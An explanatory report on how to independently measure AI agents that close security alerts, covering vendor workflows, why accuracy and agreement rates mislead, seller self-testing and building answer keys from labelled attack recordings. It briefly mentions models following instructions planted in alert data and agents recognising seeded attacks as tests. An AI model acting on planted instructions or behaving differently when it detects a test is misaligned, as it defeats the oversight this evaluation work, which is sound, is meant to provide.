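# Independent Verification of AI Agents That Close Security Alerts

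## What the agent decides and what a check must measure

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team, in-house or hired, that watches an organisation's computers, networks and accounts for attacks and responds to them. It works from telemetry, the recorded activity of those systems. Detection rules raise an alert when activity in the telemetry matches a suspicious pattern. The first decision on an alert, known as triage, is whether to close it as harmless or escalate it to a human analyst for deeper investigation.

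Security companies now sell AI agents that triage alerts. A large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, reads the alert, examines related records and returns a verdict with a written reason. In some products, the agent then closes the alert without human review. If the alert was a trace of an attack, nothing remains in anyone's queue to show it. An organisation that wants to know how often this happens must measure it deliberately, after settling which decision it is measuring and which errors count.

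### One alert, from rule to closure

Alerts come from rules that people write in advance, and these rules are usually broad. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for triage agents built around Wazuh, a SIEM (security information and event management system), which stores telemetry, runs the detection rules and answers searches. One Wazuh rule in the test fires when a web server returns a 400 error, which can mean that an attacker is guessing the addresses of hidden pages. Another fires on successful logins to a mail server, and all 433 of these login alerts in the sample were harmless.

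Elastic, which makes search and security software, has described how its own SOC handles alerts. Suppose a rule fires because somebody used an employee's account in a cloud service from an unfamiliar internet address. Elastic's workflow first runs up to 16 fixed queries on this kind of alert. One looks for a low-risk sign-in from the same address in the past 24 hours through Okta, which handles employees' logins. If any query finds a match, the workflow closes the alert without using a language model.

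If none does, the workflow gathers context, a step called enrichment. It queries more than 20 sources for details such as the user's job and location, the devices they signed in from during the past week, other activity from the address, and other alerts about the same person or machine in the past 72 hours. It also looks up how earlier cases with the same details ended. A language model receives all this in a note and compares the alert with Elastic's published articles on attackers' techniques. The first line of its answer gives, in a fixed format, a verdict (true positive or false positive), an assessment (malicious, suspicious, unknown or benign) and a confidence (high or low). A one-line reason and a short report follow. If the verdict is false positive and the confidence is high, the workflow attaches the note to the alert and closes it, typically within a minute of the rule firing.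 Any other answer leads to further investigation by specialised agents and a written case for an analyst.

Elastic's workflow does much of the searching before the model receives any input. Other agents choose their own searches. Those that Tsegai and colleagues tested started with only the alert. They could list other alerts by rule, machine and time, follow an address or user name through the records, count alerts over a period, or look for spikes and rare combinations. Each agent decided what to fetch and when it had enough evidence, so it could fail by misreading a record or by never looking for the one that mattered.

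A third design prescribes the searches but leaves a model to weigh the results. In *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025), a system from a university group and staff of the vendor Fluency Security, one agent routes the alert to one or more of seven workflows, such as the one for two logins from places too far apart for anyone to have travelled between them in time. Other agents run that workflow's searches, and a last one writes the report. If any workflow calls for escalation, the alert escalates. CORTEX sorts the remaining alerts into four classes: suspicious but expected behaviour, a flawed rule, bad data, and "undetermined", meaning too little evidence. All four count as needing no action, so an alert the system could not resolve is treated the same way as one it found harmless. Anyone checking a product should therefore ask early on what happens to its unresolved alerts.

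### Closing by query and closing by judgement

The two ways Elastic's workflow closes alerts need different checks. A fixed query returns the same result every time it runs on the same data, and a reviewer can find some flaws by reading it, before running any test. For example, the Okta query above matches on the internet address but doesn't check who signed in. An intruder working through an employee's hijacked laptop would share that employee's address, and a single match is enough to close the alert. Elastic's engineers limit this risk by deciding which queries apply to each rule.

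A model's judgement has no such text. Elastic prefers queries where they suffice because a model can invent facts, follow instructions that an attacker has planted in the data, or reason differently from one run to the next. The model's written reason helps an analyst who reads it, but it may go unread when the workflow closes the alert automatically. The remaining way to check the model is to count its errors over many alerts.

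Products often combine fixed rules with an AI model. Microsoft describes its agent for suspicious emails as reasoning in context instead of applying static rules, but its Defender product also has built-in rules that handle some low-severity alerts, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Defender XDR now automatically tunes low-severity alerts*. Critical Start, which runs security monitoring for other organizations, uses a rule-based layer to resolve known harmless behaviour and an AI agent that only recommends verdicts to analysts, according to Help Net Security's *Critical Start expands MDR capabilities with multi-agent AI system* (2026). A reported share of alerts "closed automatically" may include many that were closed by rules, which tend to handle the easier alerts, so a check of the model has to count the model's closures separately.

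### Why most alerts are harmless, and why the two errors differ

The best public count of alerts connected to successful attacks comes from a single SOC. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. The center's nine-member SOC faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% of the alerts were connected to a successful attack.

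Few of the rest were malfunctions. For 2020 to 2022, the researchers attributed at least 49% of alerts to benign triggers, where the rule matches what it was written to match but the activity has a legitimate explanation. Outside testers whom the centre had engaged to probe its defences set off 2.7 million of these. Old systems with weak encryption and partner organisations' websites hosted on the centre's machines set off others. Another 27% of alerts were failed attack attempts, and about 24% remained unexplained even after two of the SOC's analysts helped review the categories. These proportions will not carry over to a bank, because the centre runs an unusually open network for visiting researchers and the study covers only network alerts. But interviews in *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, support the general pattern, as practitioners there also attributed most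 of their false alarms to benign triggers.

Recognising a benign trigger requires local knowledge that the alert does not contain. Among the persistent "attackers" in the Illinois data, the most active address had made attempts on 573 days. It belonged to a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the defences and had not documented. An agent that did not know this would have good reason to escalate. However, agents that learn to expect such explanations may invent them for alerts that have no benign cause.

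These proportions also affect the consequences of errors. If the agent escalates a harmless alert, an analyst investigates it manually, which takes about 30 minutes by Elastic's figure, and finds the mistake. If it closes an attack alert, nobody may review the alert again, and the SOC learns of the attack only if a later step sets off another alert or somebody notices the damage. Of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues could compare with the alert records, network alerts failed to detect four, which users, administrators or other tools found. A SOC cannot calculate an error rate from such chance discoveries.

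A wrong closure can also lead to more wrong closures. In a later design, Elastic's agents look up how analysts closed cases from the same rule over the past 30 days, because a rule with 48 false alarms out of 50 is probably raising another. If one of those 48 was an attack that an analyst closed by mistake, it counts as evidence for closing the next case.

### How far products had gone by late 2026

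Microsoft states more plainly than other vendors that its agent closes alerts. Its phishing agent starts when a user reports a suspicious email, and resolves the alert itself if it judges the report a false positive. Microsoft says more than 90% of reported emails in most organisations are false positives, so the agent can close most of the alerts it handles. At the RSA Conference, a large security trade meeting, Microsoft (2026) extended the agent to alerts about user identities and cloud systems, though its documentation still marked these extensions as previews in May. An Alert Triage Agent was generally available when the company announced its Perception platform on 17 November, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more*. Customers must approve high-impact actions in Perception, but closing one harmless-looking alert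 is unlikely to count as high-impact.

SentinelOne, a competitor, said in August that its Purple AI was carrying out more than 8,500 critical autonomous investigations a day and that over a third of eligible customers had it running, according to Help Net Security's *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI*. Customers decide where the software may act alone. The 8,500 figure does not measure how many investigations ended in a closure that no human saw.

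Other companies keep a person closer to the decision. Google put a triage and investigation agent into public preview in November 2025, according to a post on its forum (WendyWillner, 2025, *Be one step ahead with the Google SecOps Alert Triage and Investigation*). A year later, Elastic released a technical preview of AlertZero, whose agents investigate alerts and propose responses (Daws, 2026, *Elastic launches AlertZero AI workers for SoC teams*). Elastic lets customers choose how much to automate and where a human must approve. In its own SOC, besides the automatic closures described above, analysts were clearing most alerts with a single click in Slack by August 2026. A check should cover these closures too, because the agent has done the investigating and a click may not mean that the analyst reviewed its work.

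### Four outcomes and five measures

Scoring an agent means comparing its decision with the ground truth, which is what happened behind the alert, established independently of the agent. If an attack counts as the "positive" case, each alert falls into one of four groups.

- True positive (TP): an attack alert that the agent escalates.
- False positive (FP): a harmless alert that the agent escalates.
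- True negative (TN): a harmless alert that the agent closes.
- False negative (FN): an attack alert that the agent closes.

When Elastic's agent gives the verdict "false positive", it means that the detection rule raised a false alarm. If the agent is right and the workflow closes the alert, that alert counts as a true negative in the agent's own score. Microsoft's software also gives analysts a separate class for expected activity such as security tests, which other companies would file under false positives. Anyone comparing two products first has to translate their labels into the four groups.

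Four of the measures below come straight from these counts. The fifth, the agreement rate, needs no ground truth at all.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all alerts | Share of all decisions that were right |
| Miss rate | FN / (TP + FN) | Share of attack alerts that the agent closed |
| Closure reliability | TN / (TN + FN) | Share of closed alerts that were truly harmless |
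| Investigation load | (TP + FP) / all alerts | Share of alerts that humans still had to examine |
| Agreement rate | Same verdict from agent and analyst / all alerts compared | Share of alerts on which the two agreed, rightly or wrongly |

Suppose three hypothetical agents each review the same 10,000 alerts, 20 of which come from attacks. The first agent closes every alert. The second escalates 100 alerts, including 10 of the 20 from attacks. The third escalates 500, including 18 of the 20.

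| Agent | TP | FP | TN | FN | Accuracy | Closure reliability | Investigation load | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes everything | 0 | 0 | 9,980 | 20 | 99.80% | 99.80% | 0% | 100% |
| Escalates 100 | 10 | 90 | 9,890 | 10 | 99.00% | 99.90% | 1% | 50% |
| Escalates 500 | 18 | 482 | 9,498 | 2 | 95.16% | 99.98% | 5% | 10% |

Accuracy ranks the three in exactly the wrong order for anyone worried about attacks. The agent that closes everything is 99.8% accurate and misses every one. Investigation load favours it too. Closure reliability gets the order right, but all three agents score within a fifth of a percentage point of one another, and a short calculation shows why. The share of closed alerts that are really attacks equals

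miss rate × share of attacks among all alerts / (1 − investigation load).

When attacks make up 0.2% of alerts, the share of closed alerts that are attacks is tiny whatever the agent does. At the Illinois centre's rate of 0.01%, an agent that closed every alert would achieve a closure reliability of 99.99%. An agent's closure reliability is therefore meaningful only when compared with the figure that closing every alert would have produced.

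The miss rate does distinguish the agents, but it needs to be read alongside investigation load, because an agent that escalated every alert would miss nothing and save no work. At 30 minutes an alert, analysts would spend 241 hours on the third agent's 482 needless escalations and 45 hours on the second agent's 90. The third agent would therefore detect eight more attack alerts but add 196 hours of needless investigation. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the attacks could do, which no formula supplies. The miss rate is also the hardest of these figures to measure precisely, because it rests on 20 alerts out of 10,000, and finding the ones that the agent closed means searching through thousands of harmless closures.

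The miss rate per alert can also misrepresent how many attacks an agent missed. In the Illinois records, Yang and colleagues linked 1,101 alerts to a break-in through a misconfigured database in November 2021, and one alert to a later case of an internal account mining cryptocurrency. An agent that escalated all 1,101 and closed the one would have a miss rate of 0.09% over the two cases, despite missing half the attacks. An agent that escalated only one of the 1,101 might still have led an analyst to the break-in, yet its miss rate would be above 99%. A check should therefore count misses both by alert and by attack. Neither count covers attacks that set off no alert, since those never reach the agent.

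Agreement rate is the easiest measure to obtain, because a SOC already has its analysts' verdicts on file, and sellers like to quote it. Stellar Cyber reported 99.7% agreement across 138,475 alerts from customer trials, according to Help Net Security's *Stellar Cyber's Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time* (2026). But analysts make mistakes. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, a field study with 12 employees of one SOC, found that their decisions were correct in 83% of cases. An agent that judged all those alerts correctly would have agreed with the analysts 83% of the time, while an agent that copied all their errors would have scored 100%. Twelve people in one SOC are too few to establish how often analysts err in general, but any error rate above zero would give a fully correct agent a lower score than one that copied the errors. Where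 nearly all alerts are harmless, an agent and an analyst who both close almost everything will also agree almost always, regardless of how either handles the attacks.

### What "independent" has to mean

Even the right measure is unreliable if the seller can influence it. A verifier, meaning whoever measures the agent's decisions, is independent only if neither its pay nor its evidence depends on the seller. For the evidence, this means the seller must not control the test cases, the answers, the scoring or the publication.

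Whoever picks the test cases determines how hard the test is. Twenty noisy scans of a web server make an easier test than twenty quiet password thefts, and a seller that knows the cases beforehand can tune its agent to them. It also matters who controls the answers, both before the test, when the agent must have no access to them, and afterwards, when someone rules on disputed alerts. If the answers come from analysts who could see the agent's verdict while deciding, its mistakes can enter the answer key and be scored as correct.

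More than a quarter of the Illinois alerts were attack attempts that failed, and the scorer has to decide whether closing one of those counts as a miss. The scorer also has to decide how to count CORTEX's "undetermined" alerts and any investigation that crashed halfway. Each choice is defensible and each changes the miss rate, so the scorer has to fix them before seeing results. A seller that may veto publication can commission five tests and release only the best. Readers of the published report cannot know about the other four, even if every verifier worked honestly.

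A study can meet some of these conditions and fail others. Tsegai and colleagues took their telemetry and labelling procedure from other researchers' published datasets, and they stored the labels where no agent could reach them. The cases and answers therefore came largely from outside, but the team wrote the scoring software, published the results and designed AIDA, one of the agents in the comparison. A SOC that tests a product on its own past alerts is independent of the seller and controls the cases, answers, scoring and publication. However, its answer key is usually its analysts' old verdicts, so the test measures how often the product agrees with them.

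## Reading the seller's own accuracy figures

Companies that sell triage agents publish figures on how well their agents work, usually from tests they grade themselves. The seller picks the alerts, supplies the right answers, chooses which measure to report and decides whether to publish. Some sellers also write seeded attacks, which are harmless imitations run so that the tester knows the right verdict in advance. A seller can make each of these choices in good faith and still get a flattering number, because the people who build an agent tend to test it on what they built it to handle.

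### Answers from the seller's own analysts

CrowdStrike (2025), one of the larger security vendors, claims "over 98% decision accuracy" for the triage agent in its Charlotte AI product, across alerts from computers, user accounts and cloud systems. A footnote defines accuracy as the rate at which the agent's decisions agree with those of Falcon Complete, the CrowdStrike team that monitors customers' systems.

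Falcon Complete's analysts supply both the answers used to score the agent and the data used to train it. That data comes from their past decisions and their daily reviews of the agent's output. Suppose the team habitually closes alerts about a remote-access tool because administrators use it, and one day an intruder uses the same tool. If the agent has learned the habit, it and the team both close the alert, and their agreement raises the agent's score.

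The figure still has some value. Analysts who handle intrusions at many companies are probably better judges than most customers' own staff, and an agent that often disagreed with them would be hard to recommend. High agreement is good evidence that the agent has learned to decide as these analysts do, but measuring how often they are wrong requires answers from another source.

Elastic reports that the agents in its own SOC went from 60% to 92% correct without a change of model. It compares the agent's verdict with the reason an analyst records when closing the alert, so each verdict the analyst accepts counts as correct. The analyst can see the verdict before recording a reason, and one-click clearing makes the verdict easier to accept than to dispute.

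One change behind the 32-point gain was the look-up of past closures described earlier. The agents now read the analysts' past answers and are then scored against the analysts' next ones. Some of the gain probably reflects better investigation, since Elastic also gave the agents the written guide for each detection rule and data on how risky each user is. The rest may reflect better prediction of what the analysts will write. Elastic could separate the two by asking analysts to judge a random sample of alerts without seeing the agent's verdict.

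### Stellar Cyber's 99.7%

The 99.7% agreement rate that Stellar Cyber published in August 2026 comes from 124 days of customer trials of its Agentic Auto Triage software. In its announcement, Stellar Cyber calls the study independent but doesn't name the organisation that ran it. It quotes a research vice-president at EMA, an industry analyst firm, praising the results, but doesn't credit him or EMA with the study.

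The data came from end-of-trial reports, but accounts differ on who wrote them. Help Net Security's version of the announcement calls them "customer-submitted". Its later article, *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* (2026), says customers received them. If customers wrote the reports, the evidence at least began outside the company, but if Stellar Cyber wrote them, it was recording its own product's performance. The announcement offers readers a full trial methodology, and a buyer should use it to find out who wrote the reports before giving the figure any weight.

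The buyer should also find out whether the analysts saw the software's verdict before giving their own, as they do in normal use. Stellar Cyber's product manual, *Alert Auto Triage*, says that the software classifies alerts before anyone reviews them and that an analyst can then confirm or override the verdict. A trial run this way would have recorded agreement whenever an analyst accepted the verdict shown. If the scorer counted every verdict that nobody overrode, the trial would also have recorded agreement on alerts that nobody opened. If the analysts judged blind, they must have matched the software almost every time across three outcomes (closed, escalated or filed as informational), which seems unlikely given that the analysts in the field study described earlier were wrong in 17% of cases.

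The manual gives two more reasons for caution. First, it recommends that analysts prioritize alerts marked as true positives or inconclusive. This is sensible for catching attacks, but it directs attention away from alerts closed as false positives, where any missed attacks would be, although the manual also advises reviewing those regularly. Second, when an analyst overrides a verdict, the software changes how it classifies similar alerts later. If the trials used this feature, the software was learning from the same people whose verdicts determined its score.

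At five minutes each, judging 138,475 alerts from scratch would take analysts about 11,500 hours, so it is unclear how many of them had a human verdict.

Stellar Cyber says that the software closed 64% of the 138,475 alerts as false positives, or about 88,600, and escalated 15%. But Help Net Security reports only 8,047 closures, which it describes as 64% of the software's verdicts, and 1,875 escalations. That makes about 12,570 verdicts, or 9% of the alerts. The product's default settings may explain the gap, because the software automatically analyses only cases that it scores as critical. If so, the trials tested it on a small and unusual part of the alerts, and a buyer needs to know what happened to the other 91%.

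The 99.7% figure implies about 415 disagreements if it covers all 138,475 alerts, or about 38 if it covers only the verdicts. The miss rate depends on how many of the disagreements were attacks that the software closed and how many attacks there were, and Stellar Cyber reported neither number. The table works through two readings of the larger total, using hypothetical assumptions that do not come from Stellar Cyber.

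| | Low reading | High reading |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed number of attack alerts | 21,186 (all 20,771 escalated alerts, plus the misses) | 277 (0.2% of all alerts) |
| Assumed number that the software closed | 415 (every disagreement) | 100 (about a quarter of the disagreements) |
| Miss rate | 2% | 36% |

The low reading uses the worst assumption about the disagreements, so 2% is its maximum, and the smaller total gives the same result. But it holds only if about one alert in seven comes from an attack. At the Illinois centre, about one in 10,000 was connected to a successful attack. Stellar Cyber's manual defines a true positive more broadly, as malicious or policy-violating activity that calls for investigation or response, so an employee running forbidden software would count. If most of the escalated alerts were of this kind, as the high reading assumes, real attacks are rare and 100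 closed ones make up a large share of them. The published percentages are consistent with this reading as well as the low one.

Both readings also depend on the analysts' verdicts being correct. When the software and the analyst both close an alert about a real attack, it counts as agreement. If that happened in one of every thousand of the 88,600 closures, the software would have missed another 89 attack alerts and the agreement rate would still be 99.7%.

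Despite the figure, Stellar Cyber expects human review to stay for the foreseeable future. Lisa Liu, its communications manager, told Help Net Security that a single mistake could grow into a disaster.

### Attacks that the seller writes

Seeded attacks avoid the dependence on analysts' verdicts, since whoever stages the attack knows the answer. D3 Security uses them to test Morpheus AI, which links alerts from different tools into an "attack path" that reconstructs an attack, for example from the first deceptive email to the theft of data. According to D3's *Who Watches the AI?*, the company generates a multi-stage attack across systems such as email filters and login services, feeds the resulting alerts to Morpheus without revealing how they fit together, and compares the path Morpheus draws with the real one. D3 scores how much of the attack Morpheus found, whether Morpheus linked the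 right alerts in the right order, and how many stages it identified from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. D3 uses the results to tune the product before the next release.

Staging attacks is a good way to find faults during development, but it is weaker evidence about attacks in general, because D3 knows which tools Morpheus can read and can only stage attacks its own staff have thought of. Once D3 has tuned the product on the results, a high score on similar attacks mainly shows that the tuning worked. The white paper gives no measured score. Its sample dashboard shows Morpheus finding 87% of attack paths, but D3 labels every value there as illustrative.

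D3 also argues that counting true and false positives is obsolete for a product like Morpheus, because one alert can belong to several attack paths or to none. D3 is right that alert counts can misrepresent attacks, as the Illinois break-in with its 1,101 alerts showed. But however the software reasons, it either closes or escalates each alert, and each alert either came from an attack or didn't. A buyer can still count those four outcomes, as well as missed attacks.

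D3 also argues that analysts can see a wrong path at a glance, so nobody needs to take statistical samples. That may be true of the paths Morpheus draws, but if Morpheus wrongly treats an attack alert as harmless, there may be no path to look at.

For live operation, D3 Security proposes measures that it says require "zero separate validation", including the share of investigations that reach a conclusion, the time this takes and the share of cases that need human intervention. An agent that closed every alert within a second would score very well on all three. D3 adds a "hardening rate", which tracks how often customers turn the AI's repeated proposals into automatic rules. In D3's design, a human must confirm the AI's conclusions, while approved rules close incidents without human review. A rising hardening rate shows that customers trust the software more, but if analysts had been confirming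 a wrong proposal out of habit, turning it into a rule would repeat the mistake automatically and remove the person who might have caught it.

### How the choice of measure changes the headline

D3 Security has criticised other sellers' accuracy figures too. Its *100 Wrong Verdicts a Day* points out that an agent with 99% accuracy makes 100 mistakes a day if it handles 10,000 alerts a day. If 20 of those alerts came from attacks, as in the earlier comparison of three agents, the agent could get all 20 right or all 20 wrong and still have 99% accuracy.

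A narrower measure can be just as hard to interpret. Rapid7 (2025) advertises "99.93% benign alert accuracy" for its AI triage, which its own managed-service analysts validated. The phrase could mean that the software correctly closes 99.93% of harmless alerts, in which case it doesn't measure how the software handles attacks. It could also mean that 99.93% of the alerts the software closes are harmless, which is closure reliability. Under the second meaning, an agent that escalated 500 of 10,000 alerts would wrongly close six or seven attack alerts among the other 9,500. That would be about a third of all attack alerts if there were 20 in total, or about 3% if there were 200.

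CrowdStrike has published a much lower accuracy figure than 98% for related work. *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage* describes a model that learned to reason in writing before giving a verdict on Windows alerts. On alerts kept out of its training, the model was right 82.6% of the time, while leading general-purpose models scored roughly 55% to 71%. The result shows how much a headline accuracy figure can depend on the test. It does not contradict the earlier claim, since the alerts differ and the models may too.

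The same post includes a more useful pair of numbers. When CrowdStrike set the confidence threshold so that 98% of the model's "false positive" verdicts were right, the model could close 64.8% of the harmless alerts. At the same reliability, a version that gave its verdict without reasoning first could close only 21.8%. For every 1,000 harmless alerts in the test, the reasoning model would close 648, along with about 13 real threats. The post does not include the ratio of real threats to harmless alerts, so readers can't calculate the miss rate. It would be 1.3% if there were 1,000 real threats for every 1,000 harmless alerts, and 13% if there were 100.

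Some metrics don't measure correctness. According to Help Net Security's *Stellar Cyber 7.0 adds measurable workflows for AI-powered SOCs* (2026), the "Case Metrics" added in Stellar Cyber's October release track how long a case waits before an analyst acknowledges it and how long it takes to resolve. A SOC needs to know both, but a wrongly closed attack can look like a quick resolution.

### Studies that test something else

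The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) is a better-controlled study, but it measures how an agent affects the people who use it. The Alliance, an industry association, randomly assigned 148 participants to investigate simulated alerts either by hand or with Dropzone AI, a commercial agent. Each participant investigated one alert about Amazon's S3 storage service and one about Microsoft's Entra login service.

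Participants with the tool were 22% more accurate on one alert and 29% on the other, and they finished 45% and 61% faster. Their reports stayed as detailed throughout, while detail fell by 27% among those working by hand, which the Cloud Security Alliance connects to fatigue. Dropzone is a member of the Alliance and supported the project, but the Alliance did the analysis and states that Dropzone had no influence on the content.

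Random assignment makes it reasonable to credit the tool with the improvement, but the result does not carry over to unattended closure. Both alerts were already escalated when the participants received them, so the study did not test the decision to close or escalate. A person also drew the conclusion each time and could correct the tool's mistakes. Although 148 participants is a good number, two alerts are too few to reveal the kinds of alert on which Dropzone's agent fails.

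Simbian, another seller, publishes a leaderboard of language models running in its own agent. The ranking can help Simbian, or a customer who can choose the model, decide which one to use. It does not compare Simbian's agent with anyone else's, and the company benefits if its agent looks capable, whichever model comes first.

### Why self-testing is still worth having

Sellers have data that outsiders lack. CrowdStrike can draw on more than a decade of its analysts' decisions about real intrusions, which an outside verifier could not easily obtain because the records contain customers' private data. Sellers can also test faster than outsiders. D3 runs its simulated attacks before every release, and CrowdStrike retests its agents as new models appear. In the Dropzone study, by contrast, participants did their investigations in July and August 2025 and the report came out in October, by which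 time a seller could have changed its product. Without self-testing, customers would be the first to discover that an update had made an agent worse.

Customers can also check some claims in a trial, which gives sellers a reason to be careful. D3 stages attacks in a prospective customer's environment while the customer watches. Stellar Cyber suggests starting with critical alerts only and reviewing the verdicts for a week before automating more.

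A week of ordinary alerts will show whether an agent escalates too much, but it may contain hardly any attacks. A SOC with 1,000 alerts a day would receive 7,000 in the week. If attacks caused 0.2% of those, that would be 14 alerts. At the Illinois rate, there would probably be one or none. The buyer therefore needs to seed the test with attacks, preferably ones the seller has not seen.

D3 Security proposes another test for live demonstrations, in which the buyer cuts the agent off from one of its data sources in the middle of an investigation. A language model may be unable to tell a search that failed from one that found nothing, unless the software around it records the difference. The agent passes if it escalates the alert and names the missing source. If it closes the alert, it has treated missing evidence as evidence of harmlessness. D3 presumably expects its own product to pass, but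 the test works on any product and takes a few minutes.

A trial cannot reveal which results a seller withheld. Suppose an agent misses one attack in five on average, and the seller tests it on 20 attacks. The agent has about a 7% chance of missing at most one. If the seller runs five such tests on different attacks, the chance of at least one result that good rises to about 30%, and the seller can publish only that result, as a miss rate of 5% or less.

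The most useful things a seller can provide are the number of attack alerts in the test and the number of those alerts that the agent closed. The questions below help a buyer judge where those counts came from.

| Choice | Questions for the seller |
|---|---|
| Alerts | How did you select them, and what share of all alerts in that period were they? Which kinds did you leave out? How many did fixed rules close before the AI saw them? |
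| Attacks | How many separate attacks were there? Who wrote them? Had you tuned the agent on these or similar attacks? May we add our own? |
| Answers | Who decided what the right verdict was? Did they see the agent's verdict first? Did their past decisions train the agent? How did you score alerts that nobody reviewed? |
| Measure | What exactly did you divide by what? How many alerts did the agent leave for humans? How did you count investigations that failed or reached no verdict? |
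| Publication | How many tests did you run, and may we see the others? Who could have stopped the results from coming out? Did you test the version that we would be using? |

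## Establishing what really happened

To score an agent's verdicts, a tester needs an answer key, which is a list of alerts with the ground truth for each. There are five ways to get one. The tester can use published recordings of attacks in which somebody has marked every event the attacker caused, stage seeded attacks, wait for investigators to confirm real incidents, or pay experts to judge alerts afresh. The cheapest option is to reuse the verdicts in the SOC's old tickets, the records its analysts kept as they worked.

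| Source | Cost | Realism | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded attacks, annotated event by event | High to make, low to reuse | Simulated staff and a scripted attack | Unmarked traces of the attack count as harmless |
| Seeded attacks | Moderate, plus some risk to live systems | Real network, imitation attack | The attack is easier to recognise than a real one |
| Incidents confirmed later | Little extra work, but months of waiting | Real attacks | Attacks that nobody discovered are absent |
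| Fresh review by experts | About an hour per alert for two experts | Real alerts | Experts lack context or share a mistake |
| Past analysts' tickets | Almost nothing | Real alerts | The original mistakes become right answers |

Seeded attacks and confirmed incidents can show that certain alerts came from attacks, but they cannot show that the other alerts were harmless. This is because nobody can be sure that the tester's attacks are the only ones on a real network, as Landauer, Skopik and colleagues (2022) explain in *Maintainable Log Datasets for Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*. In a closed test network the tester controls all the activity, so a recording made there can in principle be used to identify both the alerts that came from attacks and the ones that were harmless.

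### How AIT labels a recorded attack

Tsegai and colleagues tested triage agents on recordings made by Landauer's team at the Austrian Institute of Technology (AIT). The team built a virtual network like a small company's, with a mail server, a file share and an internal WordPress site. Between 9 and 27 simulated employees browsed, sent email and shared files. The team ran one attack plan eight times with varied details. The attacker enters with stolen remote-access credentials, scans the network and exploits a WordPress plugin to upload a web shell, a page that lets an outsider run commands on the server. The attacker then cracks a password and takes full control. A separate program smuggles documents out inside DNS requests, the look-ups that turn website names into addresses.

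Labelling goes as follows.

1. The attack scripts log what they do and when. After the run, software collects these logs, along with the addresses and user names of every machine.
2. The software splits each recorded log line into fields and loads it into a searchable database.
3. It fills in a set of rule templates with the details of that run. One template, for example, labels every DNS record that mentions the attacker's domain, and the software supplies the domain.
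4. Each completed rule runs as a search, and every line it finds gets a label naming the attack step.
5. Detection tools process the same recording and raise alerts. An alert that matches a labelled event counts as an attack alert. Every alert without a match counts as harmless.

A set of rules can label the logs, so nobody has to read them line by line. In *A Framework for Automatic Labeling of Log Datasets from Model-driven Testbeds*, 27 rules were enough to assign 15 labels across eight log files.

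An older, cruder way to do the last step is to label alerts as attacks according to when they occurred, as Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger (2023) did in *Introducing a New Alert Data Set for Multi-Step Attack Analysis*. If the mail server's virus scanner updates itself while the attacker is cracking a password, this method labels the update alert as an attack, and an agent that correctly closes it is marked as missing an attack. The code that accompanies AIT's *alert data set* can now give each alert both a time label and an event label. Tsegai and colleagues used event matching, but other tests on the same recordings may not, so it is worth checking which method each test used before comparing results.

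### When the annotation is incomplete

Treating every unmatched alert as harmless is safe only if the labels cover every trace of the attack. AIT's recordings contain 20 kinds of log file, and the team labelled eight. If the attack left a trace in one of the other 12, an alert about that trace would match no label and be wrongly treated as harmless. In AIT's earlier recordings, the labelling software looked for lines similar to known attack lines, so it could also miss attack lines that looked different.

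Suppose 50 of 1,000 alerts come from an attack, but only 40 of them are labelled as attack alerts. An agent closes 4 of those 40 and 8 of the 10 unlabelled ones. Its measured miss rate is 4 out of 40, or 10%, while its true miss rate is 12 out of 50, or 24%. Scoring against the labels also counts the 8 unlabelled attack alerts that the agent closed as correct closures, and the 2 that it escalated as false positives. An agent may well fail to recognise the same attack traces that a labelling rule fails to find. If the unlabelled alerts were no harder than the labelled ones, the measured miss rate would still be about right.

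Testers can reduce the problem by checking a published answer key before relying on it. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) generated alerts from Windows logs that others had recorded, reviewed the labels supplied with the logs, and corrected some of them. In an agent test, the most useful alerts to review are those labelled harmless that the agent escalated. Some of these disagreements will be the agent's errors and others the annotator's. Checking only these alerts would favour the agent, so the tester should also review a sample of the alerts it closed.

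Other parts of an attack leave no trace to label. AIT's scripted attack could have cracked the password on the attacker's own computer, outside the monitored network, but the team ran this step on the company's server so that the recordings would contain detectable traces. That suits a data set for testing detection tools, but it makes the attack more visible than a careful intruder's might be. Visibility also depends on which records the tested system receives. *DeepChronos* (2026), which used only AIT's network traffic to study attack detection, had to leave out the labelled attack steps that appear only in other logs. A tester should note which attack steps appear in the telemetry available to the agent. Steps that don't appear reflect gaps in the SOC's monitoring and shouldn't count against the agent.

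Even with complete annotation, some alerts cannot be classified from the log line alone. Tsegai and colleagues took each of their 225 attack alerts, masked the timestamp and process number, and searched the recording for an otherwise identical line with the opposite label. They found one for only three of the alerts. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password can leave the same line as the account's owner. Only the events before and after distinguish the two, so an agent or expert who sees just the line has to guess. Two of the three alerts were among the 26 attack alerts that all five agent designs in the study closed, but identical lines do not explain why the agents closed the other 24.

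### Attacks on a live network

Seeded attacks run on the organisation's own network, with its real employees and unusual local practices. The tester should log each command with its time, machine and account, as AIT's scripts do, because somebody still has to work out which alerts the attack caused.

An agent may be able to recognise a seeded attack as a test. One of the detection rules that fired on AIT's recordings has the name of the scanning tool Nmap in its title, so an agent learns a good deal before it investigates. The SOC and the test may also label the same alert differently. At the Illinois centre that Yang and colleagues studied, alerts set off by hired testers counted as benign triggers because the SOC had invited the testers in. An agent that closes such an alert because it recognises the tester's address is correct by the SOC's standard but fails the test. Seeded attacks should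 therefore come from accounts and addresses that the agent has no reason to associate with testing. A later section on sampling covers how many attacks a test needs.

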